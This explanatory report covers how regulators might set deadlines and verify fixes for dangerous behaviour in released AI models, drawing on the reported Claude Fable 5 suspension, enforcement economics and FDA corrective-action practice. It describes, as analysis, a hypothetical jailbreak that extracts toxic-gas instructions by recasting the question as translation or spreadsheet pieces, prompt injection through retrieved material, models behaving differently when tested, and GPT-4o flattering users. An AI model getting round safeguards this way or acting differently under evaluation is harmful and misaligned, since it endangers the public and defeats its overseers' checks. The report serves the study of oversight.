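# Deadlines for fixing dangerous AI model behaviour, and how to check that the fixes last

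## What it means to fix a released AI model by a deadline

Companies that sell access to AI models sometimes learn after a release that a model can do serious harm, and a government may then have to decide how soon the company must fix the problem. This happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, having learned of a way around its protections against misuse for hacking. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order 18 days later, after the company had trained a new filter against the reported technique.

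The case raises three questions that come up whenever someone finds a flaw, meaning a behaviour or weakness of a released model that can cause serious harm. The first is how long a regulator should give the provider, the company that develops the model and makes it available, to fix the flaw. The US order took effect at once. The second is what proof of a fix the regulator should accept. Researchers at a US Commerce Department centre tested the old and new protections, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The third is what should happen when a fix fails. Anthropic expects people to find more ways around its protections. Regulators of drug factories have faced the same questions for decades and have kept records of what happened.

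### Six clocks

A demand to fix a model "within 30 days" can refer to any of six deadlines. The table gives an invented limit for each, counted in days from discovery of the flaw.

| Clock | What stops it | Invented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The provider tells the regulator about the flaw | 3 days |
| Contain | A quick step stops the harm and leaves its cause in place | 5 days |
| Plan | The provider submits a dated plan that names the cause and the intended change | 15 days |
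| Correct | A change removes the cause | 60 days |
| Verify | Evidence gathered after the change shows that the flaw is gone | 90 days |
| Close out | The regulator formally states that the provider has corrected the violation | 120 days |

People most often confuse containment with correction. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) separates the two in a response procedure adapted from cybersecurity, in which the provider first restricts the model and only then repairs it, looks for the root cause and restores service. The paper's title is a little misleading, because most of the "corrections" it lists are containment measures that restrict who can use a model or what comes out of it.

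Suppose a chatbot normally refuses to explain how to make a certain toxic gas, but gives working instructions when a user splits the question into pieces and presents them as lines of an old manual to translate. An outside researcher tells the provider on day 0, and the provider informs the regulator on day 2. On day 4 the provider installs a filter that blocks every conversation in which the gas or its ingredients appear. This stops the instructions from getting out, though chemistry students complain. On day 14 the provider files its plan to retrain the model by day 55, because safety training covered direct questions but hardly any translation tasks. The provider has now met three deadlines, and a newspaper could fairly report that it acted fast.

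The engineers then collect 400 conversations that drew out the instructions, train the model to refuse them, and release the new version on day 55. As proof, they show that the model now refuses all 400, but these are the same conversations they trained it on. The regulator's testers switch off the filter and run a held-out test, whose cases the engineers have not seen. They put the pieces into a spreadsheet, and the model gives the instructions again. The cause is still there on day 60, so the provider has missed the limit for correction, and by day 90 it has no working correction to verify. On day 100 it ships a routine update that improves the model's coding, so all the earlier tests were run on a version that is no longer in use. The case is still not closed out on day 120. Hardly any customers have noticed, because the filter has worked throughout, which also removes much of the provider's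 reason to hurry.

Real deadlines do not always make clear what must be done by the date they set. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted the social network X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised images of real people made with its chatbot Grok, and its deadline expired on 9 January, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Four days is enough time to reply and perhaps to install a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model.

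There is also no agreed way to decide which flaws deserve the shortest deadlines. Anthropic is drafting a severity score for jailbreaks, the techniques that get users past a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. For the worst class, Anthropic undertakes to begin containing the problem with "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no date for a correction.

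### Where a provider can change a model

A chatbot, or an agent that takes actions as well as writing text, consists of several parts. At the centre are the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the parts around them: instructions, memory, tools, guardrails, and a software loop that carries out the model's actions and feeds the results back to it. As a rule, the further from the weights a provider intervenes, the faster it can act and the less it changes.

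Access is the quickest thing to change. A provider can ban a user, cap the number of requests, keep only trusted customers or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic received the US order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues mention two older systems, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, which were withdrawn after 16 hours and three days, before many other products depended on them. These measures don't change the model, so the flaw returns when access is restored. If the restriction is only partial, the remaining users still have the flawed model. When the company behind Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers, Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims publicly said this did not solve the problem.

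A provider can change the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, within hours. In April 2025 OpenAI noticed that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that engineers edited the system prompt late on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback to the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt leaves the tendency in the weights, so a long or cleverly steered conversation may bring it out again. A rollback replaces the weights with older ones, so the update's improvements disappear and any flaws of the older version return.

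Rolling back an agent requires restoring more than the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the prior configuration, memory format and tool versions, and warns that some side effects cannot be reversed. An email the agent has already sent would be one example.

Input and output filters are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Changing one takes days or weeks. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready within the 18-day suspension, and later spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules for its biology filter, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. The model behind the filter can still do everything it could do before. Filters also block harmless work (the new Fable classifier flags more ordinary coding requests than the old one), and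 users search for gaps in them. DW reported that X had announced technical blocks on undressing people in photographs. Afterwards, the nonprofit AI Forensics found that users could still get round Grok's restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Tool permissions govern what a model can do outside the conversation, such as browsing, running code or spending money. A provider can withdraw a tool it runs by changing a setting, but if customers have connected their own tools, each customer may have to act. The model still makes the same bad decisions but is less able to carry them out. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises security alerts and is misled by instructions an attacker has planted in the material it retrieves. The remedy "is not a single model patch" but a combination of narrower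 tool permissions, labels on outside content, human confirmation before the assistant downgrades an alert, and logs of what it retrieved and did.

Changing a model's weights requires further training and is usually the slowest fix. OpenAI says its engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. They test many small adjustments separately, merge them into one model and evaluate the result. OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o this way in about a year. O'Brien and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its capability to produce them, so that capability may remain after retraining.

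Whether a change counts as a correction therefore depends on what caused the flaw. If a badly worded system prompt caused it, rewording the prompt is a correction, and retraining would be wasted effort. Fable 5 is harder to classify because its flaw can be described in two ways. If the flaw was a gap in the old classifier, the new classifier corrected it. If the flaw was the model's ability to write code that exploits a software weakness, the new classifier only contains it, though Anthropic would add that weaker models could produce the same code. A regulator has to define the flaw before it can set a deadline for removing it.

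### Why "fixed" is hard to establish

A language model can give a different answer to the same request each time, so engineers cannot test a fix once and expect the same result tomorrow, as they could with a replaced bracket. The model builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random. In an agent, Hydari and Iqbal explain, one different token can lead to a different search or command, whose result then affects everything after it. Engineers can replay a run exactly if they keep the weights, the full input, the settings, the random number generator's starting point and the computing environment the same. A replay shows them what happened in that run, but they cannot control the web pages, databases and people that the agent will encounter in use.

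A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the random draw switched off. The company Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times through standard software and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The number and type of processors can also change the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. A model that passes a test on the tester's machines may therefore answer differently on the provider's.

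Testers cannot try every input to a model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, sequences of just 20 tokens. They are counting outputs, but the same calculation applies to requests. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. Testers therefore use a sample, and the result holds for the kind of case in that sample. For example, Anthropic's figure for its new classifier, which blocks over 99% of attempts, applies to the specific technique in the report that had alarmed the government. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes a similar limit on verifying that something has been deleted from an agent, which is that the result covers only what was checked and does not guarantee deletion everywhere. Some models also recognise that they are being tested (evaluation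 awareness) and may behave differently when they do.

Test results soon go out of date when a model is updated often. A later change can cause a regression, meaning a new fault or the return of an old one, even when nobody intended to alter that behaviour. OpenAI suspects that GPT-4o became sycophantic because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the training signal that had been limiting flattery. A regulator that closes a case on one version has to decide whether the next version reopens it.

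All of this assumes the provider still controls the model. Some providers publish the weights for anyone to download, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. The provider can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall old copies or make their owners switch. A deadline for these models can therefore apply to little beyond the provider's future releases.

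### Drug factories as a comparison

Drug manufacturing poses the same basic problem, because outsiders cannot see a drug's quality. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a patient usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work. Testing is of limited help, since a manufacturer may test only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. The agency therefore regulates how companies make drugs as well as what they make. It inspects plants, follows up reports of bad products, and can move from written findings to warnings to court action. The law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug, so the agency can act before anyone has shown that a tablet is defective. An AI regulator that learns of a flaw before anyone has used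 it to do harm is in much the same position.

Stopping supply also does damage in both fields. The FDA usually advises patients to keep taking drugs from a company that has broken the rules, because interrupting treatment could seriously harm their health. Few people depend on a chatbot as they do on insulin, but Anthropic objected that the US order recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. Companies know that the regulator's heaviest sanction harms the public as well as the company.

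There are serious objections to comparing AI models with drugs. A drug company settles on a manufacturing process, validates it, and tests every batch against an approved specification before release, as FDA training material describes. Inspectors can hold the plant to its own written procedures. An AI provider changes its product every few weeks, and no comparable specification lists everything a general-purpose model may and may not do. An investigator walking through a plant can see mould on a ceiling or a missing signature in a logbook, but can't spot a model's faults by looking at a file of weights. Unlike tablets, models also have adversaries, who work hard to find requests that get past the models' defences.

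Some of the differences make an AI model easier to test and fix than a drug. Testing often destroys a tablet but does not damage a model, so a regulator can run millions of trials. A provider that runs its model on its own computers can replace every copy in about a day, whereas a drug company must retrieve boxes from pharmacies, and the FDA cannot force it to. However, this central control also means that a bad update reaches every user at once, with no unaffected batch to fall back on.

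These objections matter most when the drug records are used to predict how long a fix will take, since a plant needs months to rebuild a sterile production line and retraining a model takes weeks. The records are more useful for learning how companies behave under a deadline, such as whether they look for the cause or repair only what the inspector wrote down, and whether they maintain the repair after the inspector leaves. Those decisions depend on cost, management's attention and the chance that somebody checks, all of which an AI provider has to weigh too.

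## What enforcement theory predicts about deadlines and penalties

Economists usually assume that a company breaks a rule when it expects to gain from doing so. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) applied this idea to offences ranging from robbery to tax evasion. On this account, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by spending the same time and money elsewhere. In Heyes's (1998) version for companies, a company that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk complies if the cost is no higher than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If complying costs $1m and the regulator detects one violation in ten, the penalty must be at least $10m for such a company to comply.

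### Real and cosmetic repairs

A provider that has to fix a flaw can make a real repair, or a cosmetic one that removes the symptoms the regulator knows about and leaves the cause. The provider in the toxic-gas example made a cosmetic repair, perhaps without meaning to, when it trained its model on the same 400 conversations that it later used as proof. Let R be the cost of a real repair, C the cost of a cosmetic one, q the chance that verification exposes a cosmetic repair, and P the penalty if it does. The real repair is the cheaper choice if

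R − C < q × P

Suppose a real repair costs $40m and a cosmetic one $5m, so the cosmetic repair saves $35m. If q is 0.3, the penalty must exceed $35m ÷ 0.3, or about $117m. If better testing raises q to 0.9, a penalty of about $39m is enough.

This assumes that a provider whose cosmetic repair fails verification pays the penalty and never has to do the real repair. If the regulator also requires the real repair, a cosmetic one costs $5m at first and then, with probability q, another $40m plus the penalty. If q is 0.3, the penalty now needs to exceed only about $77m. If q is 0.9, a cosmetic repair has an expected cost of $41m before any penalty, so the provider would do better to spend $40m on the real repair at the start. A regulator with a very good test and the power to reopen cases would hardly need fines to deter cosmetic repairs, unless the provider gains a lot by delaying the expense.

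In the simple formula, only the product of q and P matters. Becker pointed out that this makes rare but enormous penalties cheaper for the government, because it spends less on detection. In practice, penalties can only go so high. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, mentions statutory limits, public unease about severe punishments that fall on very few offenders, and companies' inability to pay more than they own. Some large corporations put their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets for this last reason. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* calls the evidence mixed on whether offenders respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size.

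How a regulator raises q also matters. Companies sometimes spend money on passing inspections instead of on complying, for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector's samples are less likely to come from the dirty part. In a model that Heyes describes, more frequent inspections encourage this spending and can even increase pollution, while more thorough inspections discourage it. For an AI model, running the same 400 test conversations every week would be frequent inspection, and writing new ones would be thorough inspection.

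### What a day of delay is worth

A daily fine deters delay only if it exceeds what the provider gains by waiting another day. Suppose a provider makes $5m a day from a flawed feature. The regulator orders it to keep the feature switched off until a safe version is ready, and fines it $250,000 for each day it disobeys. The provider still gains $4.75m each day it leaves the feature on. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the regulator will collect, the fine would have to exceed $10m a day to deter it.

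The same fine could be large enough in other circumstances. Suppose the provider has installed a filter, the feature is running safely behind it, and only the $40m correction remains. Waiting then protects no revenue and only lets the provider keep the $40m for longer, which is worth about $11,000 a day at an interest rate of 10%. The $250,000 daily fine is more than 20 times that. (The gain from waiting would be larger if the engineers could otherwise be finishing a new product.) A fine that builds up daily, the method in one US bill on AI, can therefore be far too small to prompt containment but large enough to prompt correction.

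A single fine for missing a 60-day deadline gives a provider no reason to hurry once the date has passed, because it owes the same amount whether it finishes on day 61 or day 200. Under the principle economists call marginal deterrence, each further step of wrongdoing needs a further penalty. The principle also applies to reporting. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a company that reports a breakdown in its pollution equipment must also repair it. In the model, if the fine for the breakdown is too high, companies keep quiet and more of the equipment stays broken. AI providers are often the first to know about flaws in their own models, so a regulator that wants to hear about flaws should punish concealment and failure to repair much more heavily than the flaw itself.

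### Why companies comply when fines are small

The simple formula does not fit the facts well. Heyes cites figures from Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) showing that Connecticut officials recorded about 800 environmental violations in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221 each. Companies still complied most of the time.

Harrington explained this with state-dependent enforcement, in which the regulator treats a company according to its record. Companies start in a lenient group, with few inspections and small or no fines. If inspectors catch a violation, the company moves to a strict group with frequent inspections and heavy fines, and it can return only after inspectors find it in compliance.

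Cason and Gangadharan (2006) give numerical examples of the scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In one, complying costs 200 per period. The chance of an inspection is 20% in the lenient group, where the fine is 50, and 50% in the strict group, where the fine is 300. A strict-group company that violates can expect to pay 150 per period, which is less than 200, so the fine alone would not make it comply. But a company stays in the strict group as long as it keeps violating, whereas a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of release. After release, it can violate at an expected cost of only 10 per period plus the risk of being sent back. With future costs discounted by 10% per period, violating forever costs 1,500 in total, and complying until release costs about 877. If a clean inspection brings only a 10% chance of release,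 complying costs about 1,737 and the company is better off violating. The strict group therefore improves behaviour only if companies have a realistic chance of leaving it.

The model also implies that a company with moderate compliance costs will comply while it is in the strict group and start violating again as soon as it leaves. Companies with low costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. If drug plants behave this way, many violations should return after the FDA closes a case and relaxes its scrutiny, even when the plant really had fixed them.

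Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, who made repeated choices for real money. With the numbers above and a 90% chance of release, the model predicts that nobody in the lenient group will comply and everybody in the strict group will. The actual compliance rates were 11% and 63%. Students complied much more often in the strict group, but still far less than predicted, so a regulator should not expect the threat to work on everyone who would profit by obeying.

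Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) showed that Harrington's result may fail when companies have different compliance costs and the regulator does not know them, which is the normal situation. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for the low fines, in which the regulator overlooks violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Under either this explanation or Harrington's, a short list of fines does not prove that a regulator is weak.

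### Escalation in US air-pollution law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also treats companies according to their record. It puts plants with serious or repeated violations of air-pollution law into "high priority" status. These plants face more inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines, and can leave the status only after resolving every outstanding violation. One Texas refinery entered the status after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. Its next minor release drew double the usual fine, and it left the status after making two investments, including better emissions monitoring.

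*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. Its 2018 working-paper version describes data on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Pressure rose steeply with each status, and so did spending on repairs.

| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
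| Average fine per plant | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

The economists used these records to estimate how costly plants find fines, inspections, high-priority status and investment, then simulated how plants would behave under other rules. If the EPA stopped escalating but kept total fines the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage constant without escalation, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%. This is because escalation reserves heavy fines for plants that have not responded to light ones, and most plants never need heavy fines.

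The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the simulation lets costs differ between plants. In the working paper, damage rises by 167% when costs differ but only by about 21% when all plants have the same costs. The larger figure deserves more weight, though it has a wide margin of error, because differing costs are more realistic and that version better fits the plants' repeated investments. Doubling the fines for high-priority plants cuts average damage only from $1.51m to $1.47m per plant per quarter. The study cannot show the effect of the deadlines alone, because the EPA imposed them together with the inspections and fines.

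In the working paper, high-priority plants that made a large investment were back in full compliance the next quarter only 49% of the time, and 25% of the time they were still in high-priority status. A company that spends heavily on a fix may still miss a deadline or find that the fix has not worked, so a late or failed fix is weak evidence of cheating.

### The ladder of sanctions

The EPA's system has one big step. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *The Benign Big Gun*, proposed a series of increasingly severe steps, which they drew as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes fines, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator should be forgiving once a company starts to cooperate.

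One argument for escalating enforcement is that it can discourage delay. A company that expects to negotiate gains by holding out, because it may win a concession and at worst pays for the repair later. Breaking a rule can therefore be rational even when obeying would cost less than the eventual penalty. Escalation removes the gain from holding out if each month of resistance brings a heavier sanction or more inspections.

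The other argument is that companies do not act only for profit. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes found owners who agreed to expensive changes in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because they thought the inspector was right or because it was the law. Starting with punishment insults people like this and can turn them into opponents. It can also reduce q. Staff at nearly every nursing home gave inspectors a useful tip, and friendly inspectors learned more than those who acted like police. An AI regulator will often depend on a provider's own engineers to learn that a repair is cosmetic, and they may say less if they expect any admission to lead straight to a fine.

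Evidence that the full ladder works was thin when it was first proposed. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite admitted that his data on 96 Australian agencies could not show which were effective. The book repeats an official's estimate that 20% of companies will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it and the rest will obey if the 5% face a credible threat. *Building Better Compliance* notes that no systematic research ever supported those numbers. In *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite now cites later studies that support the ladder, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime.

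### Threats that nobody believes

A regulator whose only serious penalty is a shutdown may be weaker than one that can also impose moderate fines. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator that can take a television station off the air. Viewers and politicians would tolerate this only for an extraordinary offence, so stations have little reason to fear it when they commit lesser ones. Drug regulators have the same difficulty when closing a plant would cause a shortage.

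The repair inequality shows how much a penalty's credibility matters. Suppose that losing its main model would cost a provider $1bn, but the provider believes there is a 2% chance that the regulator would dare to withdraw it. With q at 0.3, the expected penalty for a cosmetic repair is 0.3 × 0.02 × $1bn, or $6m, which is less than the $35m the provider would save. A $150m fine that the provider is 90% sure it would have to pay has an expected cost of $40.5m, which is more than the saving.

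Such threats are sometimes credible. The US order on Claude Fable 5 led to a complete shutdown, and other providers will have noticed. But that order answered a security concern and was soon lifted, so it does not show that a government would do the same to a provider that was a month late with a correction. An enforcement ladder for AI would need steps between a warning and a shutdown, such as an order to switch off only the flawed feature, or a ban on taking new customers until the model passes a held-out test. These would hurt the provider while letting existing users keep most of what they depend on.

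### The argument over fixed deadlines

A strictly fixed deadline is a date after which a penalty follows automatically. Its main advantage is credibility. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it. The enemy has to take the army seriously because it can't retreat. A provider has nothing to gain from asking for more time if the regulator can't grant it. A date is also easy to check, so the public can see whether the provider met it and whether the regulator acted.

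The regulator has to set the deadline before anyone knows how hard the repair is. An automatic penalty would have fallen on many of the EPA's high-priority plants that had already paid for new equipment, just as it would have on plants that had done nothing. Officials who find a mandatory penalty unfair also tend to avoid using it. Ayres and Braithwaite note that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers when the law makes prison compulsory. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the grounds for an extension in advance, such as the provider having contained the flaw and identified its cause, but providers can then argue over each ground.

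Fixed deadlines may also encourage hurried fixes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies work that involves several tasks, or one task with several qualities, when the employer can measure only some of them. A factory worker paid by the piece will make more pieces of lower quality, and a teacher paid for test scores will neglect curiosity and writing. Stronger rewards for what the employer can measure draw effort away from what it can't, so in some cases a flat wage with no performance reward works better. A regulator can easily see whether a provider shipped a fix by day 60, but will find it much harder to see whether the fix removed the cause.

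A tight deadline can also lead the provider to choose the cosmetic repair by making the real one more expensive. Suppose the $40m repair takes 60 days, and finishing it in 30 would cost $70m because the provider has to halt other work and buy extra computing time. The cosmetic repair still costs $5m and takes a week. The table shows how large the penalty must be, under the basic inequality, before the real repair is worthwhile.

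| Chance that verification exposes a cosmetic repair | 60-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $117m | $217m |
| 0.9 | $39m | $72m |

If the penalty is $150m and q is 0.3, halving the deadline leads a provider that would have repaired its model to hide the flaw instead. If q is 0.9, the provider chooses the real repair under either deadline. Defenders of deadlines can therefore reply that the problem is weak verification, and that the deadline should be for passing a held-out test instead of for shipping a fix. This is a good reply, but it depends on having a test that exposes most cosmetic repairs.

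Where no such test exists, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests separating the work. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A regulator could similarly set a short, strict deadline for containment, since it can quickly check whether a filter or a withdrawn feature stops the known harm. It could also ask the provider to give the correction to different engineers on a longer schedule. But a longer schedule again lets the provider gain by waiting, particularly once a filter has removed the public pressure. The regulator therefore needs some other way to keep the provider working, such as frequent inspections that end only when the correction passes.

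## How the FDA sets, tracks and closes corrective actions

When the FDA finds problems at a drug plant, it generally lists them, asks the company for a plan with dates, keeps pressing the company while the work goes on, and closes the case only after checking the repair, usually by returning to the plant. It rarely sets a deadline for the repair. The agency publishes its warning letters and some figures on how long each step takes, so outsiders can follow a case from the first visit.

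### From inspection to warning letter

CareFusion 213, a subsidiary of the medical manufacturer Becton Dickinson, makes sterile drug products in El Paso, Texas. FDA investigators inspected its plant from 15 to 24 October 2025. According to the FDA's *CareFusion 213, LLC MARCS-CMS 722729* (2026), the company had received more than 2,500 complaints since September 2023 about foreign particles, suspected mould, missing components and faulty package seals. The investigators saw residue on air vents, walls and equipment in areas marked clean in the cleaning logs.

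At the end of an inspection, investigators who see problems give the plant's managers a Form 483, which lists objectionable conditions. The form is not yet a finding that the company broke the rules. The company generally has 15 business days to respond, and the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* calls the response voluntary. CareFusion dated its response 17 November, the fifteenth business day, not counting Veterans Day.

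A company has 15 working days to reply to the FDA but can take longer to fix the problem, because work such as redesigning a plant's cleaning programme can't be done in three weeks. The reply typically explains what the company thinks went wrong, what it has already changed and what it will do next.

FDA staff then review the investigators' report, the evidence and the reply, and place the plant in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means compliance is acceptable. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigators found objectionable conditions but the FDA will leave the company to correct them. "Official action indicated" (OAI) means compliance is unacceptable. The agency aims to decide within 90 days of the end of the inspection. More than 90% of inspections find acceptable compliance, so few plants are classed as OAI.

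The FDA can respond to an OAI result with a warning letter, a formal public notice of significant violations. It can also call the company's leaders to a regulatory meeting, or put a foreign plant on import alert, which helps stop its drugs at the US border. The FDA sent CareFusion a warning letter on 30 April 2026, 188 days after the inspection ended, and gave the company another 15 working days to reply.

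Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 4* (2024), staff should generally not send such a letter if they conclude that the company has already corrected the violations adequately. Promises and half-finished work usually do not prevent a letter. The company therefore has months after the inspection to correct the violations and likely avoid a letter, but it does not know exactly when this unofficial deadline will fall.

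### Whose deadlines they are

Most of the time limits in this process apply to the FDA's own staff.

| Step | Time allowed | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Form 483 | 15 business days | Company, voluntarily |
| Classify the plant | 90 days after the inspection | FDA |
| Take regulatory action on an OAI plant | 6 months after the inspection | FDA |
| Reply to a warning letter | 15 working days after receipt | Company |
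| Finish the correction | No standard limit; the company proposes a schedule | Company |
| Inspect again | "Promptly" after the agreed completion date | FDA |
| Issue a close-out letter | 65 working days after the FDA has the information it needs | FDA |

Both of the company's deadlines are for replying to the FDA, not for finishing repairs. The FDA told CareFusion, whose plant made sterile drugs, that if it could not complete its corrections within 15 working days, it should explain why and give a schedule for completing them.

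The company has no legal grace period, however, and its drugs count as adulterated in the meantime, whatever schedule it has proposed. The schedule mainly influences how long the FDA will wait. The agency can usually go to court without sending a warning letter, for example if the violation is intentional or could injure someone. A warning letter is "informal and advisory", in the manual's words, and does not commit the FDA to doing anything. The agency does not regard it as a decision over which a company can sue. Repair dates become enforceable when a court orders them, usually through a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement between the company and the government.

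The FDA's time limits for its own work are targets, and it has often missed them. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), it classified 87% of plants on time and finished 85% of its regulatory actions within six months, according to its summary for that year. In fiscal 2021, it finished only 48% of its regulatory actions on time. It sent the CareFusion letter six days after the six-month target.

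### Why the FDA rejected a promised correction

Drug companies deal with defects through corrective and preventive action (CAPA). They investigate a defect to find its root cause, change whatever caused it, look for the same cause elsewhere, and do an effectiveness check to see whether the change worked. Before making the change, the company should decide what it will measure, for how long, and what result would count as failure.

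A second FDA warning letter, *Jabil Inc. MARCS-CMS 731037* (2026), shows how a problem can recur without a corrective and preventive action (CAPA). In March 2024, staff at a Maryland plant that fills sterile injectable drugs for other companies found a mould on a filling line after a batch, and the company released the product. In June 2025 they found the same mould on the same line. The company's investigators wrote that no such isolated mould finding had ever occurred in the most protected part of that line, so they had apparently missed or discounted the earlier case. According to the FDA, their investigation again lacked a CAPA.

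Suppose the company had made a correction in 2024 and set an effectiveness check that required weekly samples from the line for 18 months and reopened the case if any mould was found. The June 2025 result would then have counted as a failed correction instead of a new event. The length of the check matters because the two finds were more than 14 months apart, so a check that ended after three clean months would have passed.

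CareFusion had done more than this. After one of its batches failed a sterility test while in storage for stability testing, the company recalled the product and traced the failure to defects in a material used to seal it. The supplier told CareFusion that such defects were inherent in the material and could not be entirely eliminated. CareFusion also found that it had no criteria for spotting them during production. It found the defects in several other batches sealed with the same lot of material, but did not extend the search to other lots from that supplier.

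After the FDA inspection, the company examined samples from all the lots, found more defects but no more sterility failures, and concluded that the problem was confined to the recalled lot. It also hired a consultant, rewrote its procedures for handling complaints, gave its investigators more training, and began to review old complaints.

The FDA judged this inadequate. If the defects are inherent in the supplier's process, the next lot may have them too, so the company had no good basis for calling the failure isolated. It had not adequately explained how it would detect, before shipping, a defect that broke the sterile seal. It also had not explained why its quality unit, the department responsible for checking such work, had let so many weak investigations through. The company had looked beyond the first lot only after the FDA pointed out the gap. The agency wrote to both CareFusion and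 Jabil that new procedures and training alone do not address failures of this kind.

CareFusion had looked for more contaminated products and found none, but this was weak evidence that no others were contaminated. As the FDA noted elsewhere in the letter, sterility tests use few units compared with the size of a batch and can miss occasional contamination. The company was also still finding the defects that had caused the first failure.

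One of the plant's own tests could not reliably show that its steriliser worked. The company ran the steriliser with prepared spores inside and took a lack of growth afterwards to mean that the spores had been killed. But it had not counted the spores in these preparations since 2015, so a lack of growth could also mean that there had been too few living spores at the start. A test can't show that a repair worked if it would give the same result without the repair. The provider in the toxic-gas example made a similar mistake when it tested its model on the conversations used to train it.

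Besides a better seal, the FDA asked CareFusion for independent assessments of how it investigates defects and runs its CAPA programme, and for a review of three years of complaint investigations. It also objected that a promise to improve cleaning did not address drugs already on the market. Investigators had cited similar failings at the plant in 2016 and 2023, which the agency took as a sign that senior management was not in control.

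At Jabil's plant, the FDA recommended that an outside consultant check whether the corrections were complete and effective before the company asked the agency to resolve its compliance status, which adds a check before the FDA's own. The agency has good reason to want more than a company's paperwork, because one batch record at the plant listed 12 operator interventions during filling, while records indicated about 200.

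### Pressure while the work goes on

An OAI result can cost a company money before the FDA goes to court. The agency may withhold approval of any pending drug application that lists the plant, and refuse certificates the company needs for exports. Government buyers may also choose other suppliers. An import alert can keep a foreign plant's products out of the US market.

These measures work much like a daily fine, because the company's losses grow until the FDA accepts the repair, but nobody has to set the amount in advance. A withheld approval may cost a company millions of dollars a month if the plant was going to make a valuable new drug, but very little if the plant makes only old products. In its fiscal 2024 report on inspections, the FDA counted 58 plants for which its staff recommended withholding an approval because problems listed on a Form 483 had not been adequately corrected.

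If a company still does not comply, the Department of Justice can ask a court to seize drugs or issue an injunction that shuts the plant until it complies. The department can also prosecute those responsible. The manual generally advises FDA staff against sending a second letter about the same violations, though it allows exceptions, such as when different managers are responsible or when several plants in one company share a problem.

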